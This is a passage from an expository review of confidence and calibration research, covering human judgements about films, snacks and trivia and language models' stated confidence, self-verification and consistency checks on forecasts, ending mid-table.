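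Laboratory tasks may also give a poor picture of everyday judgement. In *Confidence in naturalistic decision making*, Shekhar, Cleeremans and Rahnev (2026) showed people 195 clips from 30 films, each about ten seconds long, and asked questions about what happened. In one experiment, 57 people typed their answers; in another, 58 people chose from three options. The correlation between confidence and correctness across a person's answers averaged 0.52 with typed answers and 0.48 with fixed options, while it rarely exceeds 0.3 in two-choice tasks with simple images. Some of the difference may be due to the clips varying more in difficulty, which can inflate such scores as a staircase does. Participants were also underconfident. Those who typed their answers got 81% right but reported an average confidence of 75%.

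Some features of the clips affected confidence but not accuracy. Participants were less confident when a clip showed more people. Playing a film's clips in reverse order also lowered confidence, but only in the experiment with typed answers. Participants were most accurate on the calmest and the most exciting clips, but most confident on those in between. A tester who measured calibration on quiet scenes with two characters would therefore get a different result from one who used crowd scenes, and if only the quiet scenes had an answer key, the result would not apply to the crowd scenes.

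### Language models on unfamiliar subjects

How well language models' stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones varies even more between subjects. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to answer questions and give its confidence between 0 and 1. The area under the type 2 curve, which measures this separation, was 0.75 on trivia questions, which is fairly informative, but 0.53 on school mathematics, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The model's confidence ratings clustered at values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. A tester who had an answer key only for the trivia questions, and assumed the result carried over, would have trusted the model's confidence in mathematics far too much.

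Steyvers and colleagues then trained the model to report its confidence better. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the model gave its most common answer. They needed the answer key only to work out how often answers with that level of agreement were right. They then trained the model to state this figure, with a little noise added, as its confidence.

The table compares the model's combined results on three sets of questions before and after training. Calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and measures the average gap between that confidence and the share of right answers.

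| Test questions | Area before | Area after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Subjects used in training* | | | | |
| College-level multiple choice | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| *New subjects* | | | | |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
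| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The training helped on new subjects, but much less than on the subjects it covered. Calibration improved in medicine and law. Calibration error rose on common misconceptions, and the area under the curve increased for law, but neither change was statistically significant. The trained model's average calibration error was about 6 points on the three subjects used in training and almost 20 on the others, so testing it only on those three would give too low an estimate for new subjects. The variety of the training questions seems to matter, because on a related task, models trained on only one of the three sets improved little or not at all elsewhere, and sometimes got worse.

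In that task, the model saw two questions and picked the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons mostly did not help the model rate its confidence in single answers, or vice versa. After training on comparisons alone, the area for single answers on the three new subjects stayed the same or fell slightly. One exception was law, where training on comparisons reduced the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.27. The other was medicine, where, among pairs in which the model got only one question right, training on single answers raised the share in which it picked that question from 66% to 74%.

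Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines instead of improving a single sense of its own uncertainty. Training on both tasks together reduced the calibration error on the new subjects to between 0.13 and 0.15. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons but not those of Llama 3.1 70B, the second model tested. Good results with one way of asking for confidence are therefore weak evidence about another, even when the subject is the same.

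### When models check their own answers

Another way to get a confidence estimate is self-verification, or asking the model whether its own answer is true. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small open models. After a model had answered a multiple-choice question, Phalod asked it whether the answer was correct and measured how much probability it gave to "True" compared with "False". Phalod compared this with two simpler measures based on the probability the model had given to the answer itself, which were the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and their average, which adjusts for length.

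Qwen-7B was the best self-verifier. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning questions, its area under the type 2 curve was 0.89 for self-verification, 0.75 for the summed measure and 0.56 for the averaged one. On TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions, self-verification reached only 0.67, below the summed measure's 0.74.

If Qwen-7B answers only when its confidence from self-verification is high enough to keep errors to 10%, it can answer 46% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 0.3% of the TruthfulQA questions. A tester with an answer key only for ARC-Challenge could easily conclude that the method was ready for use.

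Self-verification worked less well for some of the other models. On TruthfulQA, the area for TinyLlama, the smallest of the five, was 0.36, so it tended to assign higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen-7B and was trained on the output of a reasoning model, scored 0.49. The wording of the request also mattered. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.62 on TruthfulQA when Phalod asked it to audit the answer and 0.55 when he asked whether the answer was correct.

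These models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so we can't infer from the figures how well the leading systems of 2026 check themselves, but the contrast between the two sets of questions may hold more generally. Phalod suggests that a model might detect shaky reasoning but miss a false but fluent answer, although he warns that the two sets differ in other ways too. TruthfulQA was also the only new subject on which calibration error rose in Steyvers and colleagues' study. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it consistently and approve it when asked. This is a particular concern for unchecked questions, because popular beliefs about them may never have been tested.

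### Making the inference safer

The best remedy, mentioned in the first section, is to get the correct answers to a random sample of the real questions. Even a few can reveal a serious problem. If a tester could check ten random answers from the 90% group in the drug example, she would expect nine to be right in world A and three in world B. With 100 random answers from the whole set, she could estimate overall accuracy to within about 8 or 10 percentage points, even if the full set contained a million. But the sample has to be random. If the experts skip the questions they find too difficult, the sample again covers only checkable questions.

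She can also combine the sample with the confidence reports for all the other questions. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of known answers to correct a large number of predictions. In its simplest form,

estimated accuracy = average confidence on all questions + average of (correctness − confidence) in the sample,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If average confidence is 78% overall, and the sampled answers have an average confidence of 76% but only 50% of them are right, the estimate is 78% − 26% = 52%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows how to adjust such estimates when the checked and unchecked cases differ in their observable features. The tester then has to decide whether she wants to know the accuracy on all cases or only on the unchecked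 ones, since the two may not be the same.

A good average can hide failures on particular kinds of question, and finding them takes more answers. Han and colleagues' procedure gives each case a set of possible diseases. To be 95% confident that the sets will include the right disease 90% of the time for each of ten diseases, a tester needs at least 57 confirmed cases of each. If a disease has fewer cases, the procedure includes it in every set, so the sets never miss it but don't help identify it. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases.

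*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the checked sample to train a second model that predicts when the original model is right. This can take less data than retraining the original if its errors follow a simple pattern, such as becoming steadily more common with patient age.

For forecasts and other questions with delayed answers, a tester can record the system's answers and confidence reports now and score them when the outcomes are known. Scoring some questions early can bias the result. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled in 2030 only if the event has already happened, so a system that always predicts "yes" would have a perfect score in 2030. To avoid this, the tester can choose questions with the same fixed date and score them all on that date. The result also applies only to the version of the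 system that made the forecasts, which its developer may have replaced by then.

An evaluator who can't get answers to any of the questions she cares about can still measure how much the system's calibration varies across different kinds of checkable question. A calibration error of about 5 points on each of twenty unrelated subjects is better evidence of a similar error on a new subject than the same result on only one subject. Even so, the system could be poorly calibrated on the questions that can't be checked.

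## Can confidence be tested when the choice is a matter of preference or feeling?

Checking a random sample of answers works only if somebody can find out what the right answers are. Nobody can do that for a person's choice between crisps and chocolate, so psychologists compare the choice with a second measure of how much the person values each snack. They count the choice as right if the person picked the snack that they also value more on the second measure. In Katyal and Fleming's terms, self-consistency is used in place of accuracy. The person's confidence is informative if the choices they are sure of agree with the second measure more often than the choices they doubt.

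This standard avoids the problem with scoring people's feelings against other people's ratings, because someone with unusual tastes can still get a perfect score.

### Bids for snacks

The second measure is usually a bid. People may answer carelessly if an experimenter only asks what they would pay, so researchers use an auction in which the best strategy is to bid honestly. In *The Fox and the Grapes*, participants stated the most they would pay for each of 44 snacks, up to €4. At the end, each participant drew one snack at random and rolled dice to set its price. Only participants who had bid at least that price bought the snack, and they paid the price on the dice.

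The dice set the price in this auction, so a bid affects only whether the sale goes ahead. Suppose crisps are worth €2 to someone. Her best bid is €2, because the only extra purchases she could make by bidding €3 are at prices above €2, and if she bids €1, she may miss the chance to buy them for €1.50.

In a 2013 experiment by De Martino and colleagues, which Katyal and Fleming review, hungry participants chose between two snacks, rated their confidence in each choice, and then bid for each snack separately. The difference between their bids predicted their choices better when they were confident. Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, add that confidence also rose with the size of that difference.

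The link between confidence and the size of the difference in bids is unsurprising. Someone who bids €3 for crisps and €0.50 for chocolate has an easy choice, and an onlooker who knew her bids could predict both her choice and her confidence. The finding that confident choices followed the bids more closely is more informative, because it compares choices between snacks with similar differences in bids. The comparison is imperfect, since bids are imprecise and two pairs with the same difference may not be equally hard choices.

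To make this comparison, researchers fit one curve to the confident choices and another to the rest. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* did this with 31 hungry participants, splitting their choices at the median confidence rating. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(choosing the right-hand snack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × difference in value)),

where the slope b measures how closely the choices follow the bids. Suppose b is 4.4 for someone's confident choices and 1.2 for her other choices. If she values the right-hand snack €0.50 more, she will choose it 90% of the time when she is confident but only 65% of the time when she is not.

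Those 31 participants bid before they chose, whereas De Martino and colleagues' participants bid afterwards. In either order, people may remember what they did first and make their later bids or choices match it, which would make their preferences look more consistent than they are.

Confidence can also predict whether people will later change their minds. Bulley (2022) studied choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Participants were more confident in choices that agreed with their separate valuations of the rewards. They were more likely to change their minds about choices they had made with low confidence, and a procedure designed to make them more patient shifted those choices more easily. However, confidence was also higher when the rewards were larger or closer to the present, so a difference in confidence between two offers may not reflect only how clear the preference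 is.

Researchers explain this doubt in different ways. Plate and colleagues cite studies suggesting that it comes from noise in comparing the two values. *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* argues that it comes from variation in the values a person has experienced. On this account, someone who has had both wonderful and terrible meals at a restaurant will be less sure how much she likes it than someone whose meals there were all average. Two preregistered experiments that controlled this variation supported the account, and a third found the same relation for ordinary foods. Both explanations could be partly right.

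Folke and colleagues scored each person's insight as the slope for confident choices minus the slope for the others, so the person above would get 4.4 − 1.2 = 3.2. Plate and colleagues object that this score depends on more than insight. Suppose a second person has equally good insight but twice as much noise in her choices. Both of her slopes are half as steep, at 2.2 and 0.6, so her score is 1.6. The score also depends on how readily people say they are confident. Someone who says so more often will label more of her shaky choices as confident, which lowers the slope for confident choices.

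### Confidence as a forecast of the next choice

To separate insight from these other influences, Plate and colleagues used CASANDRE, a model of how a person makes a choice and then forms confidence in it. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris developed the model in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate* for tasks with right answers. It is also the basis of the meta-uncertainty score in Rahnev's comparison of 17 measures.

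As in signal detection theory, the person compares a noisy impression (the decision variable, V_d) with a cut-off (the criterion, C_d). In a choice between two snacks, V_d is how much more one snack seems worth than the other. It varies around the true difference with a standard deviation of σ_d. If the choice is unbiased, C_d is zero.

Her confidence depends on how far the impression lies from the criterion, divided by her own estimate of the noise:

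V_c = |V_d − C_d| / estimated σ_d.

She reports high confidence if V_c exceeds a second criterion. The division matters because the same distance is weaker evidence when the noise is greater. An apparent difference of €0.60 is good evidence of a preference if her impressions usually vary by €0.10, but weak evidence if they vary by €1.

She doesn't know exactly how noisy her impressions are. In the model, her estimates of this noise are right on average but vary from one choice to the next. The spread of these estimates is her meta-uncertainty, and a higher value means poorer insight.

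For example, suppose crisps are really worth €0.50 more to her than chocolate and the noise, σ_d, is also €0.50. Today the difference seems to be €0.60, so she chooses the crisps. She reports high confidence if V_c is above 1. The table shows how her report depends on her estimate of the noise.

| Estimated noise | V_c | Implied chance of choosing crisps again | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.30 | 2.00 | 98% | High |
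| €0.50 (correct) | 1.20 | 88% | High |
| €0.80 | 0.75 | 77% | Low |

The third column shows why confidence in the model is a forecast of her own behaviour. If her best guess of the true difference is €0.60 and she knows the noise is €0.50, she should expect to choose crisps again 88% of the time. The actual chance is 84%, because today's impression was a little too favourable to the crisps. When her estimates of the noise vary a lot, she is sometimes confident in choices she could easily reverse and sometimes doubtful about choices she would nearly always repeat.

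Measures such as the M-ratio instead treat confidence as a judgement of whether a choice is correct. An ordinary two-choice test doesn't reveal the difference between consistency and accuracy, because an unbiased participant who gives the same answer to an image 84% of the time is also right 84% of the time. The two differ only when something biases her choices. Suppose stripes that tilt one degree to the right look upright to her. When they tilt half a degree to the right, she will usually answer "left", which is wrong. Boundy-Singer and colleagues cite experiments with biased choices in which confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. If her confidence did the same, she would be least confident at one degree, where her answers are evenly split, and more confident at half a degree, where she is usually wrong.

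This kind of model can apply to preferences because it requires no correct answer. The tilt that looks upright is replaced by a point of indifference, where the two options seem equally good. Confidence was lowest around this point in both of Plate and colleagues' preference tasks.

Boundy-Singer and colleagues tested the model on data from 19 people who judged the tilt of stripes at different contrasts. The model fitted worse for all 19 when the researchers left out the division by noise or assumed that people knew the noise exactly. Another analysis covered 14 people who did a similar test twice, about a month apart, and their meta-uncertainty correlated at 0.78 between the two tests. That correlation is high, but the sample is small, and Rahnev later found meta-uncertainty to be the least precise of the measures he compared.

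The score also depends on the experiment's design. Across six experiments with 160 people, meta-uncertainty tended to be higher when the task mixed more levels of noise. Boundy-Singer and colleagues had predicted this, because noise is harder to estimate when it keeps changing. A raw score from one task therefore can't serve as a benchmark for another.

### Waiting for money and playing lotteries

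In a preprint, Plate and colleagues asked whether people with good insight into one kind of preference also have good insight into another. They recruited 128 people online for three kinds of task.

In the delay task, participants made 96 choices, mostly between a smaller amount of money that day and a larger amount 4 to 151 days later. In the risk task, they made 80 choices between a sure payment and a lottery, sometimes with the odds partly hidden. After each choice, they rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that they had made the best decision for themselves. In the third task, they judged whether stripes tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. One version used a single contrast level and the other mixed five. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and paid out its result, which gave participants a reason to choose what they wanted.

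Participants didn't make separate bids. The researchers worked out how much each person valued the options from the pattern of their choices. For delayed money they used the formula

value = amount^α / (1 + κ × days of delay),

where κ measures impatience and α measures attitude to risk, which they estimated from the lottery choices. If we set α to 1 for simplicity, $40 in 30 days is worth $16 today to someone with a κ of 0.05, so she should prefer $20 now. To someone with a κ of 0.02 it is worth $25, so he should wait. With a κ of 0.035 it is worth about $19.50, which makes the choice almost a toss-up.

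The same offer can therefore be easy for one person and hard for another. This makes the M-ratio unsuitable, because estimating it requires many trials of roughly equal difficulty. When Plate and colleagues tried to estimate it anyway, the calculation did not converge on stable values.

CASANDRE can combine trials of different difficulty. Among the 105 people included in this comparison, meta-uncertainty correlated at 0.58 between the two preference tasks (95% interval 0.29 to 0.80), so the tasks could share anywhere from 8% to 64% of the variation. Between the two versions of the stripes task, the correlation was 0.84 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.91).

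These figures come from fitting two tasks together and estimating the correlation as part of the model. When Plate and colleagues simulated people whose true scores were strongly correlated, fitting each task separately gave correlations less than half the true values. So the higher figures don't just reflect a favourable choice of method, although they do depend on the model being right.

The correlation between the preference tasks doesn't seem to come from people choosing in similar ways in both. People who often took the immediate money were not significantly more or less likely to choose the lottery, and how consistently people chose explained almost none of the variation in meta-uncertainty. Some of the correlation could still come from how people use the four-point scale, which was the same in both tasks. CASANDRE includes a correction for this, but Boundy-Singer and colleagues found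 it incomplete. When they converted the same six-point ratings to stricter and more lenient four-point ones, average meta-uncertainty was 47% higher with the stricter conversion, although the median didn't change.

Evidence of a link between insight into preferences and insight into perception was much weaker, so a tester can infer little about the first from the second. All four correlations between a preference task and a version of the stripes task were positive, but only the one between the delay task and the single-contrast stripes reached what the researchers call substantial evidence. Those data were 3.4 times as likely if there was a correlation as if there was none. The tasks also differed in how people reported confidence. In the stripes task, participants gave their answer and their confidence with a single key press, could rate their confidence only as high or low, and could win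 or lose money on that rating. The weak results could be due to these differences, the small sample, or a real difference between the two kinds of insight.

Inferring people's values from their choices also makes the result depend on the formula. Suppose someone will wait up to 30 days for a larger payment but no longer, because her rent is due then. The formula assumes that value declines smoothly with delay, so it will treat some of her deliberate choices as noise. Her justified confidence in those choices will look like poor insight. De Martino and colleagues' design has the advantage of collecting separate bids, which would help reveal this problem.

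### Moods, pain and paintings

Confidence about feelings is harder to test than confidence about choices between snacks. Katyal and Fleming give the example of someone who reports feeling sad on several occasions but is certain of it on only some of them. Researchers can test how well people recognize emotions in others by showing them a face that expresses a particular emotion, but they have no equivalent way to set a participant's own mood. Her mood may also change during the experiment, so if she says she is sad at noon and not sad at three o'clock, either report could be unreliable, or both could be right.

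One approach that Katyal and Fleming suggest is to identify emotional states from behaviour or from other reports. Researchers could then test how well people distinguish these states and whether they are more confident when they do so correctly. The result would be only as reliable as the signs used to identify the states. If someone says she is calm but acts anxious, researchers need to have decided in advance which to believe.

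They also suggest estimating confidence indirectly, from people's ratings and how long they take to give them. This could avoid the need to ask people how confident they are, but the rating scale itself may affect their confidence. In a study they review, people were less confident in ratings near the middle of a scale than near the ends, whether they were rating how pleasant something was or judging age or probability. Someone who is unsure that a picture is "mildly pleasant" may therefore be unsure partly because the middle of the scale is harder to use, rather than because she has poor access to her feelings.

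Pain raises a similar problem. An experimenter can apply the same heat twice, but the second application may hurt more because the skin is already sore. If the participant then gives a different rating, she may be reporting a real change.

Aesthetic preferences seem easier to test because an experimenter can show the same pictures again, but pictures shown in between can change the choice. Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018), in *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, asked people to choose between two abstract paintings of average beauty. They then paired the chosen painting with more beautiful ones and the rejected painting with less beautiful ones, before showing the original pair again. Across two experiments with 320 and 384 participants, people reversed their choice more often after this treatment than after a control, but only when the treatment succeeded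 in shifting their preferences. If someone reverses a confident choice after seeing other paintings, it is unclear whether she misjudged her taste the first time or her taste changed.

Memory can also make people look more consistent than they are. In Belchev and colleagues' experiments, people who later misremembered their first choice were generally more likely to have reversed it. Some people who remembered their choice may have repeated it for that reason. A longer gap between the two tests would reduce this problem but give people's tastes more time to change.

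### Firm preferences that may be mistaken

Self-consistency tests can show whether people know how firmly they lean towards an option, but not whether the leaning is a mistake. Suppose a man always takes $10 today over $40 in a month and is always certain about it. His choices are perfectly consistent, and his confidence correctly predicts that he will choose the same way again. His score would be the same even if he regretted every choice a month later.

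Plate and colleagues asked participants whether they had made the best decision for themselves, and the highest rating meant that they were certain they had chosen what they truly preferred. This is a more demanding standard than stability, but the model scores the ratings as estimates of how reliable the choice was. How much this leaves out depends on what a preference is. If it is only a tendency to choose one thing over another, a person can be wrong about it only by misjudging that tendency, which the test covers. But people also choose things because they expect to enjoy them or benefit from them, and those expectations can be false. Someone who wrongly believes that a snack contains no sugar may bid more for it, choose it every time and feel sure of her choice until she reads the label.

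A researcher could ask people afterwards whether they enjoyed what they chose or regret choosing it. This would catch some mistakes, but the answers are also self-reports. If someone was certain when they chose and regrets it later, the researcher has to decide which judgement is the better guide to what was good for them.

The distinction matters because Plate and colleagues hope that tests like theirs will help clinicians assess patients' insight into their own choices. They note that taking immediate rewards at the expense of the future is common in conditions such as addiction. A patient who consistently did this and judged their own certainty accurately would have low meta-uncertainty and appear to have good insight. Bulley's results suggest that low confidence could still help a clinician find the choices that are easiest to change, but the test would not identify choices that are both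 firm and harmful.

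## What does consistency show about accuracy?

When a question has a right answer that nobody knows, consistency is only evidence about accuracy, whereas in a choice between snacks, consistency is itself the standard of success. It is better at revealing errors than at confirming answers, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, while two matching answers can both be wrong.

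Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that a candidate will win an election and 0.7 that someone else will. The two figures should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Whatever the candidate's true chance p is,

|0.5 − p| + |0.7 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.2,

so the forecasts are off by at least 0.2 in total. We know this before the election, but not which forecast is at fault. If the true chance is 30%, the whole error is in the first forecast, and if it is 50%, the whole error is in the second. The total can also be much larger than the minimum. If the true chance is 95%, it is 1.1.

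Suppose a system asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 90% of the time and "Canberra" the rest of the time. If a tester asks three times and the answers are independent, the chance that all three are "Sydney" is 0.9³, or about 73%. Asking 100 times would produce "Canberra" about ten times, but a tester who didn't know the capital would probably take those ten correct answers for mistakes.

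### Confidence as agreement among considerations

People's confidence may have the same weakness. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that someone choosing between two answers thinks of a handful of considerations, such as facts, associations and hunches. Each consideration favours one answer, and all count equally. The person picks the answer with more support, and is more confident when more of the considerations agree. In this model, confidence tracks how likely the person is to give the same answer again, even though they think they are judging whether the answer is right.

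The model also assumes that people with similar experience draw their considerations from much the same pool. If 70% of the pool for a question favours one answer, and each person draws seven considerations at random, the binomial distribution gives the figures below. The last two columns cover only the times a person chose that answer.

| Answer | How often people choose it | Average share of considerations in favour | At least six of seven in favour |
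|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the pool | 87% | 74% | 38% |
| The other answer | 13% | 61% | 3% |

People who choose the more popular answer should therefore be more confident in their choice than people who choose the other one. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the pool favours the wrong answer, most people will be wrong, and they will be more confident than the minority who are right.

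Koriat came to this idea through an early study in which people matched pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as *tuun* and *luk*, with English pairs such as *deep* and *shallow*. They were right 54% of the time when they called their answer a wild guess and 66% of the time when they thought it reasonably likely to be right. It was unclear how they could tell good guesses from bad ones.

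In his next study, 100 people matched 85 pairs, this time including many that he expected most people to get wrong. On a scale from 1 to 4, confidence averaged 2.53 for the majority's match and 2.31 for the other one, and was higher for the majority's match on 71 of the 85 pairs. When most people were wrong, those who chose the wrong match were more confident than those who chose the right one. People in the first study had seemed to know which guesses were right because the popular guesses there were mostly right.

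Koriat found the same pattern when 41 people answered 105 general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen to mislead. Confidence averaged 70.9% for majority answers and 64.6% for minority ones. He measured the link between confidence and correctness with a gamma correlation, which compares the confidence in each right answer with the confidence in each wrong one and ignores ties. The correlation averaged +0.47 on questions that most people got right, so the right answer had the higher confidence in almost three quarters of these comparisons. On questions that most people got wrong, it was −0.24, so the right answer had the higher confidence in only 38% of them.

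When the same people answered the questions again, they repeated 95% of the answers they had been more confident in and 74% of the others. On a subset of 36 questions, their confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy but 13 points lower than their rate of repetition. Koriat thinks people look overconfident partly because their confidence reflects how consistently they would give the same answer, while researchers score it against the truth. The repetition figures may be too high, since people can remember their earlier answers.

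Koriat measures the considerations themselves only indirectly, inferring how consistent they are from how often people agree with one another or with their own earlier answers. He also assumes the figure of seven. People who had to list their reasons gave about three per question, but he supposes that many other clues are hard to put into words. He acknowledges that earlier theories could be adapted to make the same predictions. The link between confidence and the majority answer is therefore better established than his explanation of it.

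### Questions that mislead most people

Psychologists usually find that people are more confident when they are right. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, argues that this result depends on which questions they ask. He compared 16 experiments on subjects including general knowledge, line lengths, memory for sentences and other people's preferences. In all 16, people were more confident when they were right on ordinary items and when they were wrong on misleading ones. He identified the misleading items from the results in 11 of the experiments, which came from his own laboratory. In the other five, the researchers had defined them in advance, so the pattern doesn't depend on sorting the items afterwards.

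He then gave 120 students a mixture of five tasks. For the analysis he kept 62 items that most students got right and 62 that most got wrong, and he matched the two sets for the size of the majority.

| | Most students right | Most students wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Average confidence | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Area under the type 2 curve | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The students were right more than twice as often on one set as on the other, but they were equally confident on both, so a tester could not have detected the difference from their average confidence alone. Over all 124 items, the area was 0.52, barely better than chance. When Koriat counted the majority's answer as correct, even when it was wrong, the area rose to 0.59.

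This complicates the advice of Gigerenzer and colleagues to select test questions at random. Koriat agrees that random selection can remove apparent overconfidence, and his students were well calibrated on the items that most of them got right. But people have adapted to their world, so they get most questions drawn at random from it right. In an earlier study with randomly drawn questions, accuracy was 79% and the area was 0.67. A random sample contains few misleading questions, so the correct answer is nearly always the majority's answer, and the sample can't show which of the two confidence follows.

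The 0.52 comes from an artificial mixture, so it is a poor estimate of people's everyday insight. Koriat thinks relying on self-consistency works well in ordinary life. But when answers haven't been checked, nobody knows how many of the questions are misleading, so a tester can't tell whether her case is closer to the 0.67 or the 0.52.

Someone with first-hand knowledge can be confident and right about a question that most people get wrong. One of Koriat's misleading questions was whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. A participant told him afterwards that he had known the right answer because he had lived in Canberra for most of his life. But a person's confidence rating alone doesn't show that they have this kind of knowledge.

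### Asking a language model again

Repeated questioning is easier with a language model than with a person, because the model has no memory of its earlier answers unless the tester includes them in the prompt. A tester can sample several answers and use the share that agree as a measure of confidence. Simple text matching would count "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" as different answers, though. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning. In its simplest form,

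entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of samples in each group. Ten answers that all name Sydney in different words have an entropy of 0, although treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3, the highest possible value for ten samples. If six answers mean Sydney, three Canberra and one Melbourne, the entropy is 1.3.

High entropy reveals errors. If only one answer can be right and the most common of ten answers appears six times, at least four are wrong. Low entropy is harder to interpret, because a system can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. When asked for Australia's capital, a system that answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the same as if the counts were reversed.

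*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated sampling with asking a model for its confidence. The researchers put 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave an answer and its confidence in it. The researchers then asked each question three more times and counted how many new answers matched the first, using text matching rather than semantic entropy. In a separate request, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be true.

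| Area under the type 2 curve | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement performed worst for both models because they often repeated their mistakes. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three new answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. Averaging agreement with stated confidence did not reliably improve the results.

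Part of the gap is due to using only three extra samples, which allow just four scores. No right answer can score higher than a wrong answer with unanimous support, so comparing the two gives at best a tie, which counts half. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors were unanimous, so its area could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × ½) / 9 = 0.78, even if every right answer had full support. More samples might have separated some of these errors from the right answers, but not errors that the model makes every time.

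The study is also so small that one or two more errors could change the areas noticeably, and Meyer and colleagues caution that it has little statistical power. The answer key caused problems too. The researchers checked every answer that the automatic scoring marked wrong, found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right, and dropped one disputed question. They don't report a similar check of the answers marked right, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

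Other evidence is mixed. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between accuracy and giving the same answer to reworded questions. That study used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat consistently. Steyvers and colleagues' results are more favourable to repeated sampling. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence that reflected how often its repeated answers agreed, and its stated confidence became more informative. This suggests that agreement contained information the original reports lacked, although the training relied on an answer key.

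Without an answer key, even unanimous agreement is hard to convert into a probability of being right, because that probability depends on the model's overall accuracy. Suppose three new answers all support a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 44% of the time, roughly the rate for DeepSeek's errors. An answer with unanimous support then has an 89% chance of being right if the model gets 80% of questions right, but only a 47% chance if it gets 30% right.

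A tester can also check whether confidence reports agree with one another. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in two further ways, including by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The new figures differed from the confidence stated after the answer by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for between 4% and 9% of answers, the confidence crossed an 80% threshold. When two versions of the question give 75% and 85% for the same answer, at least one is an inaccurate estimate of the model's chance of being right, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

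### Logical checks on forecasts

Forecasts allow stricter checks, because a tester can ask about related events whose probabilities must obey certain rules. Paleka and colleagues used ten such rules and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For example, a forecaster who stands by probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.7 for its opposite should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the tickets will be worth $1, so a trader who sells both for $1.20 is guaranteed a profit of 20 cents.

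The researchers' own measure uses a market in which prices move as the trader bets. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This gives a V of 0.043 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The researchers counted a violation when V was at least 0.01, which is about the value for 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but their V is 0.057.

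Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster is safe from guaranteed betting losses if and only if her probabilities fit together as a single coherent set (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). Such losses are therefore a good test of consistency. A tester who knows how the events are logically related can check for them completely without knowing which events will happen. If the forecaster passes, no further test of the same probabilities can find a contradiction, but Andrews stresses that the forecaster's beliefs could still be terrible.

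A forecaster can pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks without knowing anything about the world. If she answers 50% to everything, she passes seven. She fails the other three because 50% is sometimes inconsistent with her other answers. For example, if one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%. She can pass all ten by treating every basic question as a separate coin toss and working out the combinations correctly.

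Paleka and colleagues nevertheless found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. They tested versions of eight language models from 2024 on questions from prediction markets and questions written from news articles. A forecaster's average violation correlated positively with its Brier score, where a higher score means lower accuracy.

| Check | Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
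|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability when the question is reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

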